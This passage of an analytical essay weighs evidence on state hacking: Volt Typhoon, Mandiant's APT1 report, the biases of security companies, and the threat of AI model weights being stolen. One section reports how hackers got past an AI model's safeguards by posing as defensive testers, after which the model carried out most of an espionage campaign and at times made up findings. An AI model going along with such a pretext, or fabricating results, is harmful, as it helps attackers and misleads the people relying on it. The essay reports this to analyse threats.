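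Nine months later, American agencies reached a broader conclusion in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). They judged with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt it later. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

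The hackers usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router or firewall. They then stole an administrator's password and copied the database of everyone's scrambled passwords. From then on they could log in as employees and use the victim's own software, which left few malicious programs for security tools to find. In one network they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, apparently to keep their stolen passwords up to date.

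The agencies inferred the purpose from the targets the hackers chose and the data they didn't take. A small water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government. After collecting passwords, the hackers were mostly inactive, and investigators saw no theft of other data. But the hackers did look for ways into the systems that operate physical equipment, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have reached another.

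One victim was the electricity and water utility in Littleton, a town northwest of Boston. According to *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*, a blog post by the security company CybelAngel, the FBI called the utility in November 2023 to say that Chinese hackers had been in its systems for nearly ten months. Investigators later found that the hackers had taken operational data.

Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), published in October, added more detail. Lumen was one of Salt Typhoon's victims, and its security research team had been tracking Volt Typhoon for three years. In late 2023 and early 2024, American authorities dismantled a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had been hiding behind. By then the hackers had already begun using a replacement, which Lumen named Silent Train. They reach a target through a chain of hijacked home routers and office machines, then erase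 their traces. They use each chain for only one break-in.

Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, said in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) that the hackers could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that their sessions lasted about four hours on average. Lumen notified hundreds of victims and helped uncover at least four zero-days. Horka warned that his team's observations were incomplete. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the hacking had also affected Energy Department sites and utilities.

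The new evidence weakens part of the agencies' 2024 argument. Horka told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the hackers had also stolen documents about military operations, and he thinks they are both spying and pre-positioning. Lumen's list of victims includes defence contractors and satellite operators, which any spy would want to hack. The absence of theft is therefore no longer good evidence of what the group intends. Its targeting of small utilities, its interest in control systems and the location of its targets still are. The targets were most often in Hawaii, California and Texas, where the United States has major bases and supply networks for operations in the Pacific.

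Volt Typhoon weakens Gartzke's claim that cyber capabilities are "use and lose" more than it weakens the sceptics' other arguments. Governments exposed the group in 2023 and destroyed its relay network soon afterwards, yet it was still breaking into new targets in 2026. It lost some equipment and some victims through exposure, but it kept its skills. Lindsay's low opinion of Chinese military hacking, which was reasonable in 2015, also looks out of date.

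Gartzke did allow that a short disruption could help an army ready to exploit it. If China invaded Taiwan, even a few days of confusion at ports and telephone companies in Hawaii might delay American forces. Volt Typhoon seems to be preparing for the kind of case in which cyberattacks would be useful according to his theory.

### China's claim that Volt Typhoon is an American invention

In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, published three reports on Volt Typhoon. The first argued that the hackers were a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power. It said that American intelligence agencies and security companies had invented the link to Beijing to win larger budgets and contracts from Congress. The third added that American agencies have software for planting false clues in foreign languages, including Chinese.

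This accusation of threat inflation is partly reasonable. The agencies and companies did stand to gain. Zetter notes that for several years officials and researchers described Volt Typhoon in superlatives but gave little evidence. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, linked it to "the defining threat of our generation".

However, the published evidence fits the Chinese account poorly. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, but Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed hidden in some networks for five years, and no published account mentions a ransom. Software that plants false clues needs a malicious program to plant them in, but in the intrusions CISA described, the hackers mostly used the victims' own tools.

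If the campaign had been invented, many organisations would also have had to take part. Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand put their names to the 2024 advisory. Canada's agency judged the direct threat to its own infrastructure to be lower than the threat to America's, which it would have been unlikely to add if the aim was to cause alarm. Investigators working with the victims in Lumen's report found flaws that are listed in public catalogues with reference numbers. On the day Lumen published its report, researchers at Cisco described break-ins to Cisco equipment by a group whose infrastructure overlapped considerably with Silent Train (Zorz 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*). Cisco's finding gives a second company's account of the intrusions, though it is not wholly independent, because the link depends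 on Lumen's description of the network.

This evidence shows more clearly that the intrusions happened than that China was behind them. Outsiders can examine the flaws and the choice of targets, but not any secret intelligence supporting the attribution. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva that the Americans present took as an indirect admission. The remarks were ambiguous and the sources anonymous, so the report adds only a little. The targets are stronger evidence, because few governments other than China's would spend years preparing to disrupt American operations in the Pacific.

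The Chinese reports also apply a double standard, the third of Kaufmann's signs. They rely on foreign security companies' research to connect Volt Typhoon with Dark Power, but treat similar research as collusion when it points to China. A government that wants to hide a hacking campaign has a reason to call its accusers alarmists, so readers should test that charge as carefully as the original warning.

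### What the sceptics got right

No public evidence connects any of these campaigns with mass deaths or widespread physical destruction. Even Volt Typhoon, which had enough access to do some damage, is not known to have switched anything off. Volt Typhoon best fits two of the possible explanations for why no cyber catastrophe has occurred. An enemy may be able to attack but have chosen not to, or it may be saving the attack for a war. We can't tell which is right from Volt Typhoon's restraint so far.

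Lawson and Valeriano were also right that SolarWinds was not a "cyber Pearl Harbor". It was espionage, which the United States conducts too, although Senator Richard Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war". But in the same article, Lawson and Valeriano exaggerated too, writing that the hackers had achieved "a comprehensive violation of almost every government agency". The White House later counted nine compromised agencies.

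It is easy to overstate such campaigns by quoting the number of organisations exposed in place of the number that the hackers entered:

| Campaign | Time before discovery | Who noticed | Exposed | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | At least 15 months | FireEye, a victim | Up to 18,000 organisations | 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies |
| Microsoft email | About a month, possibly longer | The State Department, a victim | Almost any Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
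| Salt Typhoon | About three years | CISA and some victims | No reliable figure | Hundreds of companies |
| Volt Typhoon | Five years or more in some networks | Microsoft and government agencies | No reliable figure | Hundreds of organisations notified |

The smaller number can also be misleading, because the hackers who stole Microsoft's key could learn what American diplomats were planning without opening millions of accounts.

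### Lessons for companies with files worth stealing

A company can guard the server that holds its most valuable file and still have the file stolen by another route. The Russian hackers got in through a supplier's update. In 2021 Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's laptop, which it had probably compromised before Microsoft bought the engineer's company. Volt Typhoon targets the software that administrators use to manage every machine at once.

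Many victims learned of their break-ins from someone else. A customer told Microsoft, the FBI told Littleton, and Lumen told hundreds of others. Missing logs can also hide how long a break-in lasted. Microsoft dated the start of the email theft to 15 May 2023, but it based that date on logs normally kept for only 30 days, so the board heard that the theft might have begun earlier. Companies therefore need to keep detailed logs for longer than a patient intruder is likely to wait, and store them where the intruder can't erase them.

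Ordinary defences helped, or could have helped, in several of these cases. Salt Typhoon relied on publicly known flaws, Microsoft could have retired an old key on time, and T-Mobile's staff limited the harm by searching hard for intruders. An analyst who assumes that a state attacker is certain to succeed would be ignoring this evidence.

Model weights are also much larger than a signing key, probably running to terabytes for a leading model. A thief copying two terabytes in one four-hour session would have to send about 1.1 gigabits per second, which is more than many home connections can carry and enough for an attentive company to notice. Over 100 such sessions, the thief would need only about 11 megabits per second. Limits on how fast data can leave therefore work best if the company also tracks the total that has left over several months.

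Research secrets are easier to steal than model weights because employees discuss unpublished methods in email and internal documents, which can be copied without moving any unusually large file. The hackers who took 60,000 messages from the State Department could have taken a similar number from an AI company.

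## Why security companies publicise some attackers and not others

FireEye, which discovered the SolarWinds campaign, and Microsoft, the first company to describe Volt Typhoon, both sell security products. Much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from such companies, especially threat intelligence companies, which sell information about attackers and publish some of it in free reports. Those reports are often the only public evidence, so it matters how the companies choose what to write about.

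The most famous of these reports is *APT1* (2013), by the American company Mandiant. Mandiant said that a group it called APT1 had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. The hackers took 6.5 terabytes, roughly the size of a leading AI model's weights today, from one victim over ten months. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

### From a break-in to the front page

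Mandiant mostly saw what happened on its customers' networks. According to *The CEO who caught the Chinese spies red-handed* (Easton, 2013), it sent investigators to companies that already knew about a break-in, usually because the FBI had called them. A company that never noticed its intruders, or couldn't afford Mandiant, was unlikely to be among the 141.

This makes some of the findings hard to interpret. For example, 87 percent of the victims were headquartered in countries where English is the native language, and Mandiant concluded that APT1 focused on those countries. But Mandiant is an American company, so its customers are likely to be mostly English-speaking, whoever is attacking them. Mandiant did say that it had probably seen "only a small fraction" of APT1's spying.

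When a customer pays a security company for an investigation, the company can also learn about the attacker, which helps it attract and protect other customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence* notes that the largest firms gather this kind of information from hundreds of thousands of their clients' computers.

Mandiant was tracking dozens of groups, more than 20 of them apparently from China, and chose to write about the one it considered most prolific. With the report it released more than 3,000 indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that help defenders recognise a known attacker. Its paying customers already had them. The company's announcement, *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013), told everyone else that they could use the indicators with a free Mandiant program or with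 its commercial one. The drawback of publishing was that the hackers would now change their methods and become harder to follow.

A dispute with Chinese officials helped decide when Mandiant published its report on Chinese hackers. According to Washingtonian's *Why Mandiant Decided to Go Public About Chinese Cyber Spies*, the company began considering a much shorter report in October 2012. In January the *New York Times* revealed that hackers had broken into its network and that it had hired Mandiant to investigate. Chinese officials said there was no solid proof, which also called Mandiant's work into question. Mandiant then decided to publish a detailed report, which the *Times* put on its front page. The newspaper was covering the findings of a company it employed, although it also confirmed them with its own intelligence sources.

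The American government had reasons to welcome the report. Kevin Mandia, the company's founder, showed it to senior intelligence officials before its release, and they did not object. MPR News' *Private US firms take major role vs. cyberattacks* (2013) explains that the Obama administration wanted evidence it could use in talks with China without revealing its own secrets. At about the same time, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security issued a warning that listed many of the same internet addresses.

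Politicians sometimes claimed more than Mandiant had shown. Senator Kay Hagan said Mandiant's report "left no doubt about the magnitude of the theft of technology". The report gave good evidence of how much data the hackers took, but not of what the data was worth or what anyone did with it.

The report was also good for business. FireEye bought Mandiant for roughly $1 billion in a deal that closed on 30 December 2013, SecurityWeek reported, and *Talking with Kevin Mandia* (Primack, 2014) described Mandiant as best known for the APT1 report. But Mandiant's revenue had already been growing by an average of 65 percent a year, so the report can explain only part of the price. Mandia also expected Chinese retaliation, and the company said that attempts to hack it increased after the report came out. China's state news agency said the report "reeks of a commercial stunt". The report may have been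 good marketing, but that isn't evidence for or against its accuracy.

### Seven names for the same hackers

"APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat". The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists seven names for this group, including APT1, Comment Crew, Comment Panda and Byzantine Candor. A company that coins a name gets some publicity whenever anyone uses it. The name can also make an attribution seem more certain than it is. For example, "Panda" identifies the hackers as Chinese without indicating how confident the company is.

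Separate naming schemes make it harder to check one company's work against another's. Someone counting names could mistake one group for seven. A table that treats two companies' names as equivalent can also lead readers to mistake different groups for one, because the companies may use different evidence to decide which intrusions belong together.

### How well Mandiant's conclusion held up

Mandiant had strong evidence that the hackers were in Shanghai. It had watched them log in 1,905 times to computers they controlled, and in 97 percent of those logins their keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. It traced their activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of them serving the district where Unit 61398 had its offices.

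The evidence that they were soldiers was less direct. It rested mainly on the unit's location, mission and resources, which seemed to match APT1's. Mandiant conceded one "unlikely possibility", that another well-funded group was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

The security writer Jeffrey Carr (2013) attacked this part of the argument in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, pointing out that Intel and many other technology companies had offices within eight miles of the unit. He also found factual mistakes. Mandiant had described Hebei, a province about 600 miles away, as part of Shanghai, and Carr said that a building it thought held offices for about 2,000 people was the unit's pre-school. Mandiant executives told him that they had considered other explanations, but he thought such a serious accusation needed a more rigorous method. The Internet Governance Project, an academic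 group, accepted that the hackers worked in Shanghai, probably with at least the government's tacit approval, but reserved judgement on whether they belonged to Unit 61398.

Later evidence mostly supported Mandiant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* identified the five officers charged in 2014 as members of Unit 61398. According to the indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014), one of them, Wang Dong, used the name UglyGorilla, which Mandiant had linked to APT1 the year before. Prosecutors also alleged that the unit had assigned another officer to build a secret database about the steel industry for a Chinese state-owned company. If true, this would show who benefited from the hacking, which could not be learned from Mandiant's count of stolen terabytes.

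Mandiant was probably right about the unit, though it was careless about some details. The FBI ran its own investigation, although its investigators could have read Mandiant's report, and the indictment is only an accusation.

### The victims who cannot pay

Publicising attacks on people who will never become customers is less useful to a security company as advertising. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, tested whether companies therefore neglect attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. They collected 700 public reports about targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. They coded whether each report discussed civil society and how prominently, where the victims were, and which government it blamed, if any.

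Only 82 of the companies' reports, or 13 percent, mentioned an attack on civil society. Such attacks were the main subject of 22 reports and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned them only in passing. Just eight commercial reports tracked attacks that used spyware sold to governments, and two of those mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

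The companies also mostly blamed America's adversaries. They attributed 40 campaigns against civil society to states, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres blamed those three countries for only 6 of 17 campaigns, and blamed governments such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia for the rest. Someone who read only the companies' reports would overestimate China's share of hacking against activists worldwide, even if every accusation against China were true.

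The researchers think a campaign is more likely to get a public report if it involves an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. They examined three campaigns that Citizen Lab had already described:

- Hackers stole a journalist's emails, altered some of them and leaked them. Citizen Lab linked the operation to APT28, a group that American prosecutors tie to Russian military intelligence. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two focused on it.
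- Other hackers spent about $1,000 on a simple campaign against Tibetan activists. No company wrote about them until six months after Citizen Lab did, by which time their methods had improved.
- A group called Tropic Trooper spied on governments, companies and a Tibetan organisation. Five commercial reports covered the group and none mentioned civil society, though one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its indicators.

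The Tropic Trooper case is the most convincing, because at least one company had a clue and didn't discuss it. The APT28 figures are harder to interpret. Civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in the phishing campaign connected to the journalist's emails, and 36 percent in another APT28 campaign. If each report described one target picked at random, it would be no surprise for about 26 percent of reports to mention civil society. A report covering all of a group's activity should be more likely to mention it, but the study doesn't show how many of the 57 reports were that broad.

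Nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, so the 13 percent figure alone can't prove neglect. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause, and that independent centres have a bias of their own, towards civil society. One of the researchers, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three cases. Citizen Lab could also benefit from the extra funding for independent research that they recommend.

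The reports that companies sell privately differ from those they publish for free. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, examined 7,308 reports that two leading companies sent to subscribers between 2013 and 2018. Civil society was the third most common target, after government and finance. The category included international organisations, which may partly explain its rank. Still, the ranking suggests that these companies knew about attacks on civil society, and that much of the neglect happens when a company chooses what to publish for free.

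### Two companies watching the same 22 groups

One member of Bouwman's team was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both companies, which gave the team a rare chance to compare them. Both claimed to track the same 22 groups. On average, only 2.8 percent of the internet addresses they listed for a group appeared on both companies' lists, as did 4.0 percent of the domain names and 2.5 percent of the file fingerprints. Even for the group with the most overlap, only 21 percent of the addresses appeared on both lists. When both companies listed the same item, one usually did so more than a month after the other.

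In the second half of 2018, 13 percent of the first company's indicators also appeared on the second company's list, which is good evidence that neither company sees everything. If the first list had been a fair sample of everything the attackers used, the second company would have caught about 13 percent of it.

But the lists are not fair samples, because each company watches different networks. If an attacker uses new addresses for every victim, as Volt Typhoon now does, two excellent companies could produce lists with almost no overlap. The second company's list was also about ten times as long as the first's, so at most about a tenth of its indicators could have matched.

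Low overlap doesn't show that the indicators were false or that the companies blamed the wrong people, because companies that monitor different networks can report different indicators and both be right. The companies also may not always have been tracking the same groups. Bouwman's team matched the companies' names for groups using a public list that one security researcher maintains, and couldn't verify all of it. The comparison also covers only two companies, and only the topics that one customer had paid for.

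The team interviewed 14 professionals who use such services, the most expensive of which cost $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Most said a lot about false alarms, which waste their analysts' time, and little about missed attacks. If they are typical, security companies lose customers over false alarms more often than over missed attacks.

### Skewed reports and false ones

Those incentives fit the findings of Maschmeyer and his colleagues, who accuse security companies of "failures of omission rather than commission". They cite earlier research on exaggeration in commercial reports, but their own data concern which attacks the companies covered. Neither their study nor Bouwman's found an invented attack.

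A company that made up attacks would also risk its reputation. The head of a bank's intelligence team told Bouwman and colleagues that the team had once asked four companies about an attacker the bank could observe for itself. One knew nothing, one was "totally wrong" and two were right. After a few more tests, the bank chose the two that had been right. Few customers test their suppliers this carefully, however, and most of those interviewed relied on informal impressions.

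Rivals can check a report that includes technical evidence, as Mandiant's did, but they can't easily check what a company shares only with subscribers. *The CTI Oligopoly's Contractual Firewall* (Hagen, 2026) studied the public terms of 15 companies and found that 12 forbid customers to pass the information on. A rival may also have no data on the same intrusion, because companies' data overlaps little.

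Because they profit from publicity, security companies also reveal information that governments would miss, as they missed SolarWinds, or keep to themselves, as CISA did with its report on telephone networks. The first company to announce a discovery gets the most attention, so companies have a reason to publish quickly.

Outright retractions of an attribution are hard to find, perhaps because the companies are usually right or because few outsiders can prove them wrong. In one partial failure, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to Russia had helped rebels target Ukrainian artillery. In Computing's *CrowdStrike report described as "delusional" by Ukrainian artillery officer*, an officer rejected the claim. CrowdStrike later greatly reduced its estimate of how many guns Ukraine had lost, but still blamed the same hackers. Its report was weakest on the effect of the hacking,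 which a security company is badly placed to measure.

### When an AI company reports the attack

AI developers can now see some attacks that security companies can't, because the attackers type instructions into the developers' products. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about hackers who had misused its model, Claude. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

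According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and added measures to detect similar attacks. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* that the hackers got round Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company doing defensive tests, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Both accounts rely on Anthropic, so they should count as one source.

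The figure of 80 to 90 percent could mean several things. If Claude runs 900 routine scans and people make 100 decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, Claude has done 90 percent of the steps but perhaps contributed less than that to the operation's success. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated or made up findings, which suggests that the hackers still had to check its work.

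Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators that other defenders could look for. This is a fair criticism. Carr could check Mandiant's claims against a map of Shanghai, but the main evidence about GTG-1002 is in records that only Anthropic holds, and the company's account describes the targets by type rather than by name. A victim that published its own logs could corroborate the account, and so could another company that independently traced the same hackers.

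Some of Anthropic's claims deserve more confidence than others. The company can read what people type into its product, so it was well placed to know that someone was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It had less basis for saying who the attackers worked for, since that usually takes evidence from outside the conversation. It could see only the use of its own product, so the "first reported" attack of this kind may not have been the first to happen.

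Anthropic's motives were mixed, as Mandiant's had been. It had to admit that hackers had defeated its safeguards, which is embarrassing and makes the basic story more believable. But it also used the report to advertise that Claude was capable enough for serious hacking and that the company was watching for misuse. In this case the hackers used Anthropic's product rather than stealing it. When an AI developer accuses a competitor of copying its model's outputs, the developer is the victim and often the only witness.

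Such reports are becoming routine. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic gave dozens of groups numbered labels, much as Mandiant had done with its APTs. Security companies are also selling to AI developers. In a 2026 announcement, CrowdStrike said that China uses cyber espionage "to try to close the AI innovation gap", and advised companies building or adopting AI to include security from the start. The claim about China may well be true, but CrowdStrike would profit if those companies took its advice.

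AI developers' reports also miss hackers who run downloadable models on private computers, because those hackers leave no conversations for any developer to read. This gap will matter more as downloadable models improve. If the more careful hackers switch to those models, developers will mostly be reporting on the less careful ones.

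## What an adversary can do and what it means to do

Reports on hacking are mostly evidence of what attackers can do. To predict that a state will steal an AI model, an analyst also has to judge whether it will try, which is much harder to observe. People who issue warnings often skip this step and assume that a state able to attack will do so.

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer separated the two in a formula:

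perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Defence analysts still use a shorter version, "threat = capability × intent", which Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces to Singer's article. Because the terms are multiplied, removing either one removes the threat. Singer, writing about disarmament, suggested removing the capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell.

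The shorter version of Singer's formula drops "perceived" and "estimated", but the formula describes how threatened a government feels, which may differ from how much danger it is in. Analysts may also be tempted to leave out intent when nobody can estimate it. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of trying to steal from an AI company, and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a theft is 6 percent, but an analyst who considers only capability will report 60 percent.

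### Why analysts count weapons

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, draws on more than 30,000 documents to show how governments judged the intentions of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. British and American intelligence organisations relied heavily on counts of weapons, because they had spent years learning to track them and could present the results as numbers. American estimates were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

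Political leaders paid more attention to what the adversary did and to their own impressions of its leaders, though those impressions could be a worse guide. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain, for example, gave weight to Hitler's private assurances.

Counting weapons can also make a threat look too small. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they generally assumed it would not fight until it was ready. The war began in September 1939.

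Capability is still some evidence of intent, since governments seldom pay for weapons they never expect to need. The more uses a capability has, the weaker that evidence is. A long-range nuclear missile has very few uses, but a team of hackers can break into a telephone company one month and an AI company the next.

### Defensive hacking that looks like an attack

Intent is especially hard to infer in computer networks. Brown (2015) notes that a traditional spy works alone or in a small group, carries a light weapon at most, and looks nothing like an invading army. But a hacker who has broken in to read files may be able to use the same access to destroy them.

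Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), argues that misread intrusions could lead states into conflicts that none of them wants. A targeted attack takes long preparation inside the victim's network, so a state that might someday want to attack has to break in early. States also break in to protect themselves. When the victim finds the intruders, it can't tell whether they are planning an attack, keeping the option open or defending their own country, and it may assume the worst.

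One of Buchanan's examples involves Byzantine Candor, an American code name for the Chinese hackers whom Mandiant called APT1. An extract from the book describes how the National Security Agency broke into five computers that the group used to launch its operations, copied the group's tools and learned whom it planned to target next. The purpose was defensive, but a Chinese official who discovered the break-in would have had little reason to think so.

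A victim who correctly recognises preparations for an attack may still misjudge how likely the attack is. Lawfare's review of the book describes Nitro Zeus, an operation in which American hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems in case talks about its nuclear programme failed. An Iranian who discovered the hackers would have been wrong to conclude that the United States had decided to attack, although it was preparing to.

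Scholars debated the argument in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018). Jon Lindsay replied that states usually do nothing or respond mildly when they discover intruders. He wrote that cybersecurity research had struggled to move "from technological possibility to political probability", which also describes the gap between what an adversary could do and what it will do. Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, added that when officials say attackers have the advantage, they are often asking for more money and authority.

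Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but he had evidence that officials do misread intruders. In 1998 three teenagers and a twenty-year-old broke into military networks for fun, and senior American officials feared that the break-ins were the prelude to an attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers.

### Reading intent from the target

Sometimes the choice of target reveals what intruders want. CISA and its partners relied partly on this when they judged that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning.

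The strength of such a clue depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. Suppose 30 percent of campaigns to prepare for sabotage would break into a small water company, but only 1 percent of spying campaigns would. If an analyst at first thought spying was ten times as likely as sabotage, then after finding intruders at the water company, the analyst should think sabotage is three times as likely as spying.

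The Fletcher Forum's *Shades of Cyber Grey* observes that hackers inside a power grid are unlikely to learn much of value, but warns that a victim could mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. It proposes that states agree not to spy on power grids. If states kept to this agreement, the intentions of anyone found in a grid would be easier to judge.

The target is a much weaker clue to an intruder's intent when it is an AI company, because the intruder might want to steal model weights or to read users' conversations. Investigators would learn more from what the intruders did next. Searching employees' email could serve either purpose, but testing how much data they could move off the weight servers without setting off an alarm would point strongly to theft of the weights. So would software written specifically for the company's storage system, since such tools are hard to reuse elsewhere.

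### RAND's five categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most influential account of who could steal an AI model, sorts attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources. Each category has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system would need to stop most attacks of that kind.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
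| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that require more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
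| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. It then scored how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. Eight were probably beyond the three weaker categories but within reach of states. RAND concluded that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching that level would probably take help from national security agencies.

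The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scores are therefore least certain for strong attackers, who matter most in warnings about China.

The scores also don't show whether a state will target a particular company. Each one is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation could carry out one method against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The estimate accounts for whether the attackers would accept the cost and risk of that method, but it assumes that they already want the weights. In the formula for expected loss, the scores help estimate the probability of success but not the probability of an attempt.

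RAND's categories describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear in more than one. RAND says the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A state that ran exactly 100 standard operations, starting with the targets it values most, would attack a company ranked twentieth on its list and ignore one ranked two-thousandth. RAND doesn't estimate where an AI company would rank. It cites a remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but that figure also measures how much China could do.

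RAND argues that once a state has paid to develop hacking tools, it can reuse them at little extra cost, so even a fairly weak motive may be enough for it to do so.

### What later work has done with the levels

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research secrets. It lists 44 ways to steal them and defines five new levels of protection. It calls the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that the framework describes the protection a secret would need if an attacker of a given strength tried to steal it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the highest of the original levels into requirements for data centres.

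People can drop the "if" when they use the levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes SL5 as "the priority target of a nation state cyber effort". RAND, however, defines SL5 by what a system could withstand, and a company could build such a system without any state having made it a priority. Someone who hears that a company needs SL5 may wrongly conclude that a state has already chosen to attack it.

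### Signs that a state wants American AI

The best evidence of intent is a record of what a state has told its spies to collect. The National Security Agency found something close to this on Byzantine Candor's computers, which held plans to target White House officials and employees of defence contractors. Governments rarely publish such finds, so outsiders usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

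*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission on 30 April, describes several. Lohn studies AI and cybersecurity at the Georgetown centre that Toner leads. He says China has recruited AI researchers through the Thousand Talents Program, which offers them rewards for moving there. He also says China uses Operation Fox Hunt to coerce researchers to return, although American officials have mostly described it as a campaign against fugitives and critics of the Chinese government. Recruitment shows that China wants expertise, but many countries recruit foreign scientists, and most of this recruitment is legal.

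American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to divert advanced AI chips, and Lohn says that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth. This is good evidence that the companies want computing power, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants, because Lohn says the government was discouraging purchases of American chips to help Chinese manufacturers. Three American developers have also accused Chinese companies of training models on outputs from the developers' own models. A company that can learn enough that way may have less reason to take the much greater risk of stealing weights.

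An attempted break-in would be more direct evidence, provided that investigators could see what the intruders were looking for.

A government with good AI models of its own also has less reason to steal someone else's. Lohn says Chinese models have usually been about half a year behind the leading American ones, and that Chinese developers lead in models anyone can download. China would have more reason to steal if that half-year matters a great deal.

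### Lohn's case that the motive is growing

Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been "limited" until recently but were growing. He gave several reasons:

- The best models have begun to give hackers an advantage. A system made by the company XBow had found more software flaws than any human on a public leaderboard, and Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had attracted great interest among security experts.
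- Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.
- AI companies held lists of thousands of newly discovered flaws that nobody had fixed yet, which would be useful to any hacker.
- Stolen technology could help China's AI industry and weaken American companies' hold on foreign markets.

These motives would lead to different thefts. A spy who wanted the list of flaws could take a small file without the weights, and one who wanted to test Mythos might need only an authorized user's login. Only the last motive clearly favours stealing weights or research secrets, and it is also the least new.

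Lohn called China's incentives "mixed" and also gave reasons it might not steal a model. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable model, while China is trying to get cheap, adequate models used as widely as possible. Americans who assume Beijing shares their goal may overestimate how much it wants the leading model. China blocks American AI services, and its leaders may fear that a foreign model could contain hidden triggers or its designers' political views. However, these fears would matter less to a spy agency that only wanted to study a model than to a ministry that planned to depend on one.

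Lohn's account is plausible, but he infers China's motives from its situation and cites no Chinese plan or order to steal weights. He also gives no probability, so his testimony supports the claim that the danger is rising but doesn't show how high it is.

### When yesterday's motive is a poor guide

A state's intent to steal AI can change even if its capability doesn't. Suppose its chance of success if it tries stays at 60 percent, while its chance of trying rises from 5 to 40 percent. The chance of a theft then rises from 3 to 24 percent. So even if China had little reason to steal American AI before 2026, it may have more reason in 2027. A sceptic who concludes otherwise treats intent as fixed, and so repeats the mistake of using one term of Singer's formula in place of the whole.

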